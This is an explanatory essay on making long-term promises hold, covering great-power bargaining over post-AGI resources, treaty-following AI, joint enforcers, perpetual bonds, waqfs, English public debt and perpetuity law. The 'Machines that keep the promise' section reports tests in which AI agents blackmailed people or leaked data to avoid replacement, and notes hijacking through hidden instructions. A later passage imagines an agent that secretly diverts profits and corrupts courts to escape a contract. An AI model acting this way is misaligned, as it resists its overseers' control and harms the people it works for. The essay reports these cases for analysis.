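Both sides can prefer an equal split even when one is more likely to win. If the United States wins with probability *p*, its gamble is worth 4*p* and China's is worth 4(1 − *p*). Half the resources are worth log 5,000, or about 3.70, to either side. The United States therefore prefers the split when *p* is below about 0.925, and China prefers it when *p* is above about 0.075, so both prefer it when *p* is between those values.

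Outside that range they could still agree on an uneven split, but they would have less to gain. The table shows the least each side would accept and the surplus left to bargain over.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

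On average, waiting shrinks the surplus. If the odds are even today and next year's news will make one side a 90% favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side it is. News can also bring uneven odds closer together, but this raises the surplus by less than an equal shift in the other direction lowers it.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance, news next year will move this to 70% or 90% with equal probability, and the two sides always share the surplus equally. By Forethought's formulas, a deal today gives the United States about 5,790 units. It prefers to wait, which gives it either 5,310 or 6,990. But China loses by waiting, so it can offer better terms now. If China offers 6,150 units and keeps 3,850, both sides do better than if they wait.

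These results depend heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. Powers that valued every unit equally would rate the gamble at 5,000.5 units and would gain nothing from an even split except avoiding the losses of a contest. If value grew with the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and the split would be only about twice as good as the gamble. Governments that fear ruin more than they want supremacy are probably cautious enough for the argument to work, but a leader who would stake everything on winning is not.

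The two sides also need to agree roughly on the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 95%, each would demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes such a disagreement before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about its own army, but it couldn't prove its strength without endangering its plans. The Russians refused to compromise, and Japan went to war.

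### When one side can take everything

Even if the powers do sign, one of them may be strong enough twenty years later to seize the other's half. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some peaceful bargain to a fight, but no third party can enforce it, and at least one side has an incentive to break it.

The problem can cause a war even before anyone breaks a promise. In Fearon's model, one state is declining as its rival grows stronger. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 per period and each side values a payoff in the next period at nine tenths of a payoff now, so owning the prize for ever is worth 10. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today but only a one-in-five chance from the next period on, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, it gets at most the whole prize for one period, worth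 1, and then the stronger rival will leave it only about a tenth of the prize per period, worth 0.9 in total today. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 1.9, so the declining state does better by fighting now.

The declining state attacks, although both states would do better by sharing the prize equally forever. Its rival would gladly promise to share, but the promise isn't believable. This is a harder problem than mistrust because it arises even when the two states understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too, which matters here because supremacy may seem indivisible.

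Promises to share the benefits of AI are especially vulnerable to being broken. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article on AI agents and treaties, notes that a state lagging in AI may doubt such a promise because the leading state could abandon it as its lead grew. Ukraine's experience gives such a state reason to worry. *Law-Following AI 3*, a post on AI and credible agreements, notes that Ukraine gave up its post-Soviet nuclear arsenal in return for security assurances, which Russia has since violated.

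Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes manage without an outside enforcer. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each side 3 per period. A side that defects gets 5 once, after which the other punishes it and it gets 1 per period for ever. Let δ again measure patience, as the discount factor applied to each later period. Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defection is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

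3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

A side that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's will therefore keep its word, provided that the victim of a defection could still punish it. If defection wins everything, the defector gets 5 every year, which is better than the 3 it would get by cooperating, however patient it is. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because whoever is shot will be dead.

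Most real cases lie in between. If a defection has a probability *q* of being decisive and otherwise brings the usual punishment, the condition becomes δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. A fairly patient party, with δ at 0.9, will cooperate as long as *q* is below about 0.44. Once *q* exceeds 0.5, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. An agreement between rivals therefore has to keep a surprise breach from being decisive.

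### Growing together

The simplest way to enforce such an agreement is to keep the rivals about equally strong. Forethought proposes that the two powers grow in proportion, each watching the other and retaliating against small breaches before they add up. This works only if both can observe each other's capabilities, they grow in a way that leaves no single breach decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

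The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals under the SALT and START treaties. They checked compliance by satellite and, in some cases, by inspections on the ground. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they also limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought suggests that powers with advanced AI might similarly keep open a way of disabling each other's systems. It cites Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence.

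The arrangement can fail if a breach goes unnoticed. In the example above, if a defector collects 5 for *k* periods before anyone punishes it, cooperation requires δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With δ at 0.9, a breach is worth committing only if it stays hidden for at least seven periods. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies this as a weakness of sabotage as a deterrent, since a state can't sabotage progress it hasn't seen.

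What rivals can promise each other often depends on how well they can monitor each other. Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative* the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not identify every underground test from a distance. The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

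*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed scheme of this kind for AI, a draft treaty. It aims to halt dangerous AI development rather than share its benefits, but the monitoring problem is much the same. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Frontier training needs thousands of costly, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors could locate existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. Penalties range from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project.

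Ideas are much harder to track than chips, which are fairly practical to track. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so they would also restrict some research, using interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. These research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a small team with a good idea leaves much less evidence than a data centre.

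Existing nuclear weapons may help keep a breach from being decisive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and that dozens might survive an attempt. This lowers *q* in the condition above. However, nobody would believe a threat to launch missiles over a few extra data centres, so a patient cheat could pull ahead through a series of breaches too small to provoke a war.

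### Deals that end or come up for review

Parties that can't enforce a permanent deal may settle for a temporary one. Two powers could agree on resources likely to matter in the next 20 years and promise to negotiate again towards the end of that period. They would lose less if the terms turned out to be bad. A temporary deal would also help leaders who don't know how their own country's values will change, or who don't yet trust the AI systems advising them.

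Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which is still in force, as a precedent. The treaty provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and Forethought suggests that the review clause may have made the treaty possible.

A deal with a fixed end is more fragile. In the last period, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so the threat of punishment disappears. If both expect a breach in that period, they have less reason to comply in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. They may also race to be the stronger party when renewal talks begin. Under the great-power figures, a side that starts at even odds and becomes a 90% favourite can demand at least 3,981 units at the renewal instead of 100. The other side then loses much of the protection it wanted from the original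 deal.

A review clause avoids part of this problem, because the old terms continue if nobody can agree on new ones. It works well only if no party can ignore the old terms. That was a reasonable assumption in Antarctica, where the prize was uncertain and hard to reach.

### Machines that keep the promise

Advanced AI could let states bind themselves, much as people in the previous section did by locking away money or giving someone else a veto. Forethought describes systems that would automatically punish a rival's breach, even if retaliation no longer served any purpose. The "Dead Hand" mechanism for nuclear retaliation was a crude example. An AI version could match the punishment to the offence, which would make threats to punish small breaches more believable.

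A state could also aim the device at itself. In the great-power example, seizing everything would raise one side's holdings from 5,000 units to 10,000. If a system inside that country would reliably destroy more than half of the total, the breach would leave the country worse off. But its rival would have to confirm that the system is real, works as described and has no hidden off switch. Each state would also be inspecting some of the other's most sensitive machinery, and might learn how to attack it.

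*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a less violent way to enforce agreements, using AI agents that generally carry out their government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. Inspectors would need to check how the agents work, but could then look less closely at what the state does with them. This could reduce an old problem in arms control, where the inspections that would prove a state's honesty would also expose its secrets.

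*Treaty-Following AI* also discusses what could happen if states don't build treaty-following agents. A loyal agent with no regard for law might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that this would help its government. Other states couldn't easily tell whether the breach was ordered and might assume bad faith. An obedient machine probably wouldn't refuse unlawful orders or leak them to the press, as human officials sometimes do. The article cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

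However, a refusal depends on the agent being reliable. The article reports tests in which leading AI agents blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often despite direct instructions not to. Outsiders can also hijack agents, for example by hiding instructions in text the agents read. Someone must interpret the treaty as well. The agents could apply the standard rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could set up a special tribunal. If only some of a state's agents were bound by the treaty, the state could give the forbidden work to the others.

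In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a paper for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that two countries could align all their military and law-enforcement AIs and robots with their treaty. If a general ordered an attack that broke the treaty, his own forces would refuse. Neither country would have to be strong enough to punish the other, so the agreement could survive a large change in relative power.

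Each side would have to read the other's neural networks well enough to confirm their goals, which MacAskill considers possible in principle given future advances. Both would also need to know that no other forces existed. One hidden factory making robots not bound by the treaty could be decisive, because the victim's robots might be the only ones still following it. The systems would also have to keep their original goals as they learned, which is a separate engineering problem.

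### Building an enforcer together

Two powers that distrust each other might still trust an enforcer they built together. Forethought imagines an impartial military run by AI systems that are bound to enforce the deal and otherwise keep order. A world police force like this has not been feasible before, partly because any force strong enough to do the job would be an enormous prize for whoever captured it. Forethought thinks AI might change this, because the powers could jointly design the controlling systems, check their goals and make them resistant to tampering.

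The enforcer's size matters as much as its goals. As a crude illustration, suppose military strength is proportional to resources, so that each power has a strength of 5,000. An enforcer with a strength of 1,000 couldn't defeat either power, but it could join the victim of an attack and make the contest 6,000 against 5,000. It would need a strength above 10,000 to defeat both together. The smaller enforcer is much less dangerous if something goes wrong, but it stops being useful once one power grows by more than 1,000 relative to the other. The larger one could hold both powers to the deal through a long period of unequal growth, but neither could get rid of it.

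A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to Forethought's paper *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* goes beyond a treaty force and proposes that the United States and China jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". This would leave less to enforce, since there would be one dominant system rather than two rivals. But the two countries would have to agree on what is good, or at least on how the system should find out, which seems harder than agreeing on percentages.

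They could also merge gradually, by centralising functions that each now performs separately until neither could manage without the other. Forethought gives the example of the early members of the European Union, which pooled trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. It also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly, which would remove the most likely source of a decisive lead.

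Merging works best when the shared function is hard to rebuild. Britain left the European Union in 2020 at considerable cost, and no one could stop it. Two powers that pooled their chip factories would find separation more painful, although the country where the factories stood could seize them. Mergers are also slow. European integration took decades, and an intelligence explosion might leave rivals only a few years to become dependent on each other.

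### Deals between private parties

People and companies have an advantage over states, because a court can compel them to pay. They may not need a court if they bet wealth they already have. Both sides can put the money in escrow with a third party, who releases it to the winner. If Annie and Bob stake their savings this way, neither can spend the money before the result is known.

Escrow can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. Forethought points out that how much this matters depends on how people acquire the new resources. If governments auction stars, people will be able to buy them with today's money, so someone who wins a wager beforehand can buy more. Radio spectrum auctions are a precedent. Economists' first serious proposal for them was ridiculed, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones have raised tens of billions.

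Suppose a government gives every citizen an equal claim to some stars. If the gift made everyone a thousand times richer, a person who had staked everything she owned beforehand would have wagered only about a thousandth of her new wealth. To make a larger deal, she would have to promise part of the gift before receiving it. In most common-law countries, a person generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Forethought concludes that courts today would probably not recognise such deals, so the parties would have to enforce them privately.

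Some resources might never be for sale. For example, a public agency could manage the stars on everyone's behalf. People could then trade only influence over decisions, much as legislators promise to support each other's bills. Most democracies forbid selling votes, but vote swapping is effectively legal in the United States, and Forethought guesses that swaps that depend on an uncertain outcome would also be legal.

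A deal about moral stakes also needs somebody to declare the result. Ava and Ben could name an AI model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the wording of the question and the date for asking it, and require the model to pass fairness tests first. The model could rule for either of them or declare the deal void. An AI arbitrator could have a long public record of similar judgments and no personal tie to either party. But the choice of model and wording may largely determine the answer, so Ava and Ben could still end up arguing about the moral question. They could also agree to let a later model cancel the deal if it judges that the deal was unwise from the start.

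A court may struggle to enforce even a clear contract against a party with advanced AI. *Law-Following AI 3* imagines two leading AI companies that agree to split their future profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety. One company builds an agent that maximises the value of its shares. The agent secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to the shareholders, so the income never appears as profit that the other company could claim. It might also corrupt the legal process to defeat any claim that reached court.

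The post suggests contract terms to prevent this. Both companies would make all their advanced agents obey the law and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, could examine the agents. In a lawsuit, neither company could use an AI system that the other did not also have. Any ambiguity would count in favour of more constraints. According to the post, such a contract would probably still have loopholes, but it would at least address the most obvious ways of escaping payment.

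### Bonds that reward a later government

A government has trouble binding its successors because they control the courts and can change the law. *Enforcing Far-Future Contracts for Governments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes paying them to keep the commitment. Suppose today's voters would accept a land value tax only if it began in 50 years. The government could sell $1 trillion of inflation-adjusted perpetual bonds that stop paying interest once the tax is in force, but not before the 50 years are up. If the later government breaks the promise, it must keep paying interest forever.

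At a real interest rate of 3%, the interest would be $30 billion a year, so the later government could wipe out a debt worth $1 trillion by introducing the tax. The post suggests that no government would refuse such an offer, and concludes that there is "basically no chance of reneging".

This overlooks the possibility that the later government could skip the tax and also default on the bonds, which would save it exactly as much money as keeping the promise. The bonds therefore put pressure on it only if default is costly, for example because lenders would charge it more afterwards. If introducing the tax would lose the government political support it values at $600 billion, and default would add $400 billion to its borrowing costs, it will default. A larger bond issue wouldn't help, because the pressure can never exceed the cost of default.

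A government might also be able to default on these particular bonds without much damage to its credit. Everyone could tell them apart from ordinary government debt, so the government could repudiate only these bonds. It could tell its other lenders that their money was safe and that it was only rejecting an attempt by past voters to dictate a tax, and some lenders would probably believe it.

Another difficulty is that the bondholders collect interest until the tax arrives, so after 50 years they would have a large financial reason to lobby against it alongside the landowners. The government could also introduce the tax for a single day, cancel the debt and then repeal the tax. To prevent this, the contract would have to restart the payments after a repeal. A court would also have to decide whether a tax with hundreds of exemptions still counted.

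The post argues that misjudging the later government would cost little, because investors heavily discount payments more than 50 years away. This is true at high interest rates. Those payments make up about 9% of a perpetual bond's value at 5%, but about 23% at 3%, or $230 billion on a $1 trillion issue.

The idea may still work for a mildly unpopular law in a country that badly needs to keep its creditors' trust. It is more likely to work than a bare promise, because breaking it would be visible and somewhat expensive. But if the government controls its own courts and can borrow elsewhere, nobody can make it pay.

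### Which arrangements would be singletons

The table applies both parts of Bostrom's definition, secure supremacy and control over major features of a domain, to the great-power arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does it depend on rough equality? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth with monitoring | Yes | No |
| Staged renegotiation | Yes, at every renewal | No |
| Devices that punish a rival or oneself | Less, once they are in place | No |
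| Joint enforcer weaker than either power | Yes | No |
| Joint enforcer stronger than both together | No | Yes, if no outsider can threaten it |
| Complete merger | No | Yes, if it covers the world |
| Treaty built into all armed forces | No, once it is in place | Probably, if it covers the world |

The last case is the least obvious, because there may be no separate enforcer and both governments would continue to exist. But if every soldier and police robot on Earth follows the same treaty and prevents anyone from building others that don't, nothing can overthrow it. If the treaty also fixes how the powers divide their resources, it controls a major feature of the world. Bostrom allows for singletons without a ruler, so this arrangement seems to qualify as one, even if the treaty leaves most of life unregulated. It would not qualify if the two governments could repeal the treaty by agreement,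 since they would then still be the highest authority.

Private contracts and perpetual bonds are much weaker because they can last only as long as a state is willing to enforce contracts and pay its debts.

Arrangements among equals are safer in one important respect, because each side can resist if the other abuses its position. But equality rarely lasts as long as the promises must. If two powers start out equal and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2%, the first will be nearly 19 times as large after 300 years. An agreement that depends on their equality would have to restrain the faster one's growth throughout, and the faster one would have more power to refuse each decade.

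## How well human institutions have kept promises over centuries

If the landowner had lived in Ottoman Jerusalem in 1552, she could have founded a waqf, an endowment under Islamic law that permanently funds a chosen service from land or buildings that nobody may sell. Muslims founded waqfs across the Middle East from about 750 onwards, and some ran for centuries. Nobody has yet built a joint enforcer or an army bound to a treaty, so most of the evidence about promises on this scale comes from endowments and states.

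### A bargain between founders and rulers

Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, explains the waqf as a bargain between property owners and rulers who could not otherwise make a believable promise. Sultans changed taxes when it suited them and seized private wealth in emergencies, partly because few of their subjects trusted them enough to lend. A sultan who promised to spare an official's estates could change his mind the next year. But the law governing waqfs was sacred, and a ruler who seized one risked looking impious. A waqf therefore gave owners a fairly safe place to keep their wealth, and in return they had to provide something the public wanted.

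In 1552 Hurrem, the wife of Suleyman the Magnificent, founded the Haseki Sultan complex in Jerusalem. She gave it 26 villages, 11 flour mills, two soap plants and other property, whose income supported a soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels. Other waqfs, or Islamic endowments, paid for a lighthouse on the Romanian coast, a neighbourhood's taxes and the care of storks. By the end of the eighteenth century, the roughly 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to about a third of the state's revenue. Kuran warns that such estimates rest on debatable assumptions, but says nobody disputes the orders of magnitude.

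Most waqf founders also served their own interests. A founder could appoint himself as the first manager, hire his relatives and choose which heirs would benefit, which ordinary Islamic inheritance rules did not allow. Managers of family waqfs, which mainly benefited the founder's relatives, normally took 10% to 15% of the income. In a study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs, 75% served both the founder's family and outsiders, 18% were purely charitable and 7% gave outsiders nothing.

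An official who put his estate into a waqf in effect bought insurance against confiscation by funding public services. Suppose his estate is worth 100 and faces a 2% chance each year that the ruler will seize it. His family has a 55% chance of still owning it after 30 years, so it is worth 55 to them on average. If he turns it into a waqf, public services take 30% of the income but the yearly risk falls to 0.2%, and the family's share is worth about 66. If the original risk is only 0.5% a year, the estate is worth about 86 to them without a waqf, so he does better not to found one. The historical pattern roughly fits this. High officials in seventeenth-century Istanbul were in unusual danger of confiscation and execution, which seems to have led them to found family waqfs, while officials in Bursa felt safer and founded few.

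Kuran points out that the officials who could have stopped waqfs from permanently shrinking the state's tax base needed the shelter that waqfs provided. In eighteenth-century Turkey, members of the ruling class founded between 80% and 90% of all waqfs. An official who attacked the system would have endangered his own family's income.

Waqfs (Islamic endowments) had real but incomplete protection from confiscation. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II had more success in the 1470s, when he turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property to pay for his army and public works. This caused so much anger that it affected the struggle over his succession, and his son gave the villages back.

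### Fixed terms in a changing economy

A waqf's manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, a principle Kuran calls static perpetuity. If the founder had assigned a farm to growing cabbages, the manager could not plant apple trees. If the founder had endowed an inn on a trade route and the merchants later took another road, the manager could not use the money to run a port. Many Ottoman deeds listed changes the manager could make, but unless the founder had provided otherwise, he could make only one set of them. In 1789, some employees of the Haseki Sultan complex wanted to hire a money changer because they were handling more cash. The manager decided against it because the founder, Hurrem, had not provided for the post 237 years earlier.

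Founders had a sensible reason for this strictness. They would not be there to watch the managers, and a manager with wide discretion could easily steal. In an economy that changed very slowly, a founder might expect to lose much more from theft than from outdated instructions.

Cash waqfs, which held money instead of land and earned their income by lending it, show the danger most clearly. Founders usually fixed the interest rate in the deed. One required his waqf to lend at exactly 10% and only to merchants in the town of Amasya. When market rates rose, managers in Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs at the fixed rate and lent the money to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul at higher rates. Kuran cites the economic historian Murat Çizakça, who found that only a fifth of cash waqfs survived beyond a century and that the fixed rates were the reason.

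Vague terms were no safer. Hurrem's deed named the poor, the weak, and the righteous who lived near the holy places as beneficiaries, and almost any Muslim in Jerusalem could claim to belong to one of these groups. Within a few generations, some of the city's richest families were drawing income from her soup kitchen's endowment, and an Ottoman governor had put himself on the payroll. The government in Istanbul repeatedly removed people from the list, but the managers kept adding new ones.

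Tenants could also take waqf property more slowly, through leases. Classical Islamic law limited leases of waqf buildings to one year and of waqf land to three, so tenants had little reason to make repairs. Managers got around the limits by signing long leases that lapsed for a few days at intervals and then resumed. These tenants looked after the property better, but their children inherited the leases and eventually claimed to own the buildings and land.

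Some historians think these adaptations made the system flexible enough. For example, the managers of an Algerian waqf used powers in its deed to enlarge the endowment through shrewd sales and purchases over two centuries. A seventeenth-century Palestinian jurist left open the possibility of moving a mosque's endowment after its congregation had emigrated. Kuran replies that every such change risked a lawsuit, and that court records don't show the changes managers were afraid to attempt. This is a fair reply, but it also means nobody can measure the loss. His larger argument, that the waqf's rigidity helped make the Middle East poor, depends on guessing how the region would otherwise have developed. The evidence that fixed terms kept property in bad uses is much stronger.

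### The end of the waqfs' independence

In 1630 an Ottoman palace adviser, Koçi Bey, urged the sultan to take over most waqfs. He argued that they obeyed only the letter of the sacred law and existed to preserve family fortunes. Later sultans followed this advice in stages. Egypt nationalised all existing waqf land in 1812, and in the 1860s it began to collect the income of charitable waqfs in a common treasury. In 1839 the Ottoman government put every waqf in the empire under one ministry. The ministry could spend one founder's money on another's purpose, or on something no founder had chosen, and its funds helped pay for imperial parades, new palaces and foreign debts.

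Earlier rulers had wanted the money just as badly. But by the nineteenth century, people had watched managers bend the rules for so long that they no longer saw waqfs mainly as acts of piety. Reformers also wanted to weaken the clergy, who depended on waqf income, and European governments wanted the land available to their own citizens and creditors. The Haseki Sultan complex was 287 years old in 1839, slightly younger than the landowner's deed would be in 2326.

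### How the English state became able to borrow

In England, by contrast, a ruler's promises became more believable because other people gained the power to block him. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways for a ruler to win trust. He can keep his word until everyone expects him to, or he can accept rules that prevent him from breaking it. They have very seldom seen the first succeed. Reputation restrains a king who expects to need more loans in ten years, but a king who may lose his throne in a war this year has little reason to protect it. In the cooperation model from the previous section, his δ has fallen too low for reputation to restrain him.

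The early Stuart kings raised money through "forced loans", most of which they secured by threats. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 it cut the rate to 8%, and it repaid nothing until 1628. In 1672 Charles II's government partly repudiated more than £1 million of debt.

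In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II and brought in William III. Afterwards the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented the sort of people who lent. Several further changes made default more difficult:

- Each new long-term loan came with a tax whose proceeds went to pay the interest, so the king could not decide every year whether to pay.
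- The subscribers to a large loan in 1694 formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, and the government would have had trouble using the rest of its loan.
- From 1698, a separate fund made up the difference if one of these taxes raised too little.
- Judges became politically independent of the Crown, so a creditor could hope for a fair hearing.

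North and Weingast give several reasons why Parliament didn't start robbing people in the king's place, though its members were no more high-minded than he was. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could fund it, so a faction that wanted to enrich itself had to win over both, and possibly the courts as well. The central administration that earlier kings had used to interfere with property had also been gone since 1641, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. North and Weingast call such a settlement self-enforcing, because the main parties still have reasons to keep to it after making it. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) contrasts it with the reforms of Frederick the Great of Prussia, which depended on his own convictions and ended when he died.

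Borrowing grew enormously. The table uses North and Weingast's figures to show the debt alongside the interest rate on a long-term loan from about the same date.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6% to 30%, short-term only |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8% and 14% (two loans in 1694) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
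| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |
| 1740 | £47.4 million | 3% (1739) |

In nine years the English government's debt rose from between 2% and 3% of national income to about 40%, yet the interest rate it paid fell. Borrowers who want far more money normally have to pay a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as much less risky. Prices were also fairly stable, so the government was not shrinking its debts through inflation.

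### How much the new constitution explains

Later research has weakened this inference. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates remained high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with those in Holland, which suggests that some of the fall came from conditions across the European market. Britain did not borrow at lower rates than European countries with weaker protection of property, and it owed less per person than Holland until about 1780. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

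Gregory Clark had already challenged the argument in another way in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996). He collected the returns that charities earned on land, houses, private bonds and other assets between 1540 and 1837. If the Revolution had made property safer, buyers should have accepted lower returns afterwards, because they needed less compensation for the risk of losing it. He found no such fall and concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600.

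Clark's evidence is mainly about whether the state left private owners alone, while the debt figures are about whether it repaid its own loans. A king could easily have cheated his lenders while leaving farmers in peace. Clark's result is therefore a serious problem for North and Weingast's broad claim that 1688 secured private rights, but a smaller one for their claim about borrowing.

Sussman and Yafeh's results concern the price of borrowing more than the amount. Lenders supplied over sixteen times as much in 1697 as in 1688, and they would hardly have done so if they had expected to be treated like the lenders of 1617. Some of the increase came from higher taxes and a war that created a sudden need for money. The reforms probably helped the state borrow much more within a decade, but lenders seem to have taken about forty years to regard its promises as safe. Sussman adds in *Financial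 Developments in London* that more modest financial developments in the seventeenth century probably also helped lower the cost of capital.

There is also some doubt about which part of the settlement made its commitments last. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) uses records of 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to study how elite coalitions formed and broke up. Koyama argues that the Revolution and the settlement after 1702 did less to secure property than to establish a solid coalition of elites who agreed on the main questions. If he is right, the constitutional rules lasted because powerful living people continued to want them.

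The same Parliament was much less willing to uphold the wishes of the dead. According to *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* in Works in Progress, Parliament used its new power to untangle old property rights that were too strong and complex, which allowed investment in roads and farming. Many of these rights came from landowners who had barred their heirs from selling their estates. Lenders had friends in Parliament who would notice a missed payment, but a landowner who had died in 1600 had none. The landowner of 2026 would also be dead and without such friends for most of her 300 years.

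Even the creditors received less than they might have expected. In 2015 the British Treasury redeemed the last of its undated bonds, some of which had refinanced debts from the 1720s. The state had paid the promised number of pounds for nearly three centuries, but a bond held since 1914 had lost about 99% of its purchasing power to inflation.

### Limits on how long a family trust can last

English law allowed long-term promises about property but tried to prevent permanent ones. Kuran notes that English judges discouraged perpetual trusts as early as the fourteenth century, and that a French law of 1560 stopped founders of a similar device from binding more than two generations of beneficiaries.

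The common-law rule against perpetuities, which developed from the late seventeenth century, broadly requires a future right to property to become certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. Suppose the landowner leaves her forest in trust for each generation of her descendants in turn, and the youngest relative alive in 2026 is a baby who lives to 90. The last possible date is then 2137, so she can't provide for descendants who would first gain a right to the forest after that. Charitable trusts are an exception and can last for ever, so she could give the forest to a conservation charity for the full 300 years.

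Several American states have dropped the rule against perpetuities for family trusts. South Dakota abolished it in 1983 and Delaware largely did so in 1995, while Florida allows new trusts to last 1,000 years. The main reason was tax. In 1986 Congress began to tax gifts that skip a generation but exempted a fixed sum, which a family could then shelter for as long as state law let a trust continue. In *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that by 2003 about $100 billion had moved to the states that abolished the rule.

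Like family waqfs, these trusts arose largely because rich families wanted to protect their wealth from the state. The oldest South Dakota trusts are only 43 years old, so they provide almost no evidence about durability. A 1,000-year term means only that current law will not end the trust sooner. A legislature that abolished the rule to attract business could bring it back, or tax the trusts heavily, if voters came to resent them.

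### Franklin's two hundred years

In 1789 Benjamin Franklin added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money in small sums, at 5% interest, to young married craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend the rest for another hundred years, after which he expected it to reach £4,061,000. Each city would share that money with its state.

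Both cities kept the funds going for the full two centuries, through a civil war and several financial crises, and paid them out in the early 1990s. Boston's fund had reached about $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. Franklin had forecast the equivalent of around $18 million for each city at the exchange rate of his day. Some borrowers had defaulted, and the money had often earned less than 5%. At 4% instead of 5%, £1,000 grows to about £50,500 in a century, less than two fifths of Franklin's figure.

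The money outlasted its original purpose. As factories replaced workshops during the nineteenth century, fewer young men served apprenticeships and demand for Franklin's loans dried up, so the cities' trustees put most of the money into ordinary investments. Boston used its share from the first century to build a technical school that still trains people for skilled trades, which is probably close to what Franklin would have wanted. He had let the cities choose public works at the end of each century, and this freedom proved more useful than his detailed instructions about the loans.

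### Frozen bodies and buried waste

Cryonics organisations have an even more demanding task than Franklin's trustees. They store dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors will be able to revive them, so one long interruption in cooling permanently breaks the promise. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the Cryonics Society of California kept several bodies in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. It relied largely on relatives to pay for the liquid nitrogen, but some stopped paying. The society's president could not cover the cost himself, and by 1979 nine bodies had thawed.

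R. Michael Perry's *Suspension Failures* (1992) describes this and other losses from the period. The main exception was James Bedford, whom a group of enthusiasts froze in 1967. His family had money and kept moving him between storage sites until the organisation Alcor took over his care, and he is still frozen.

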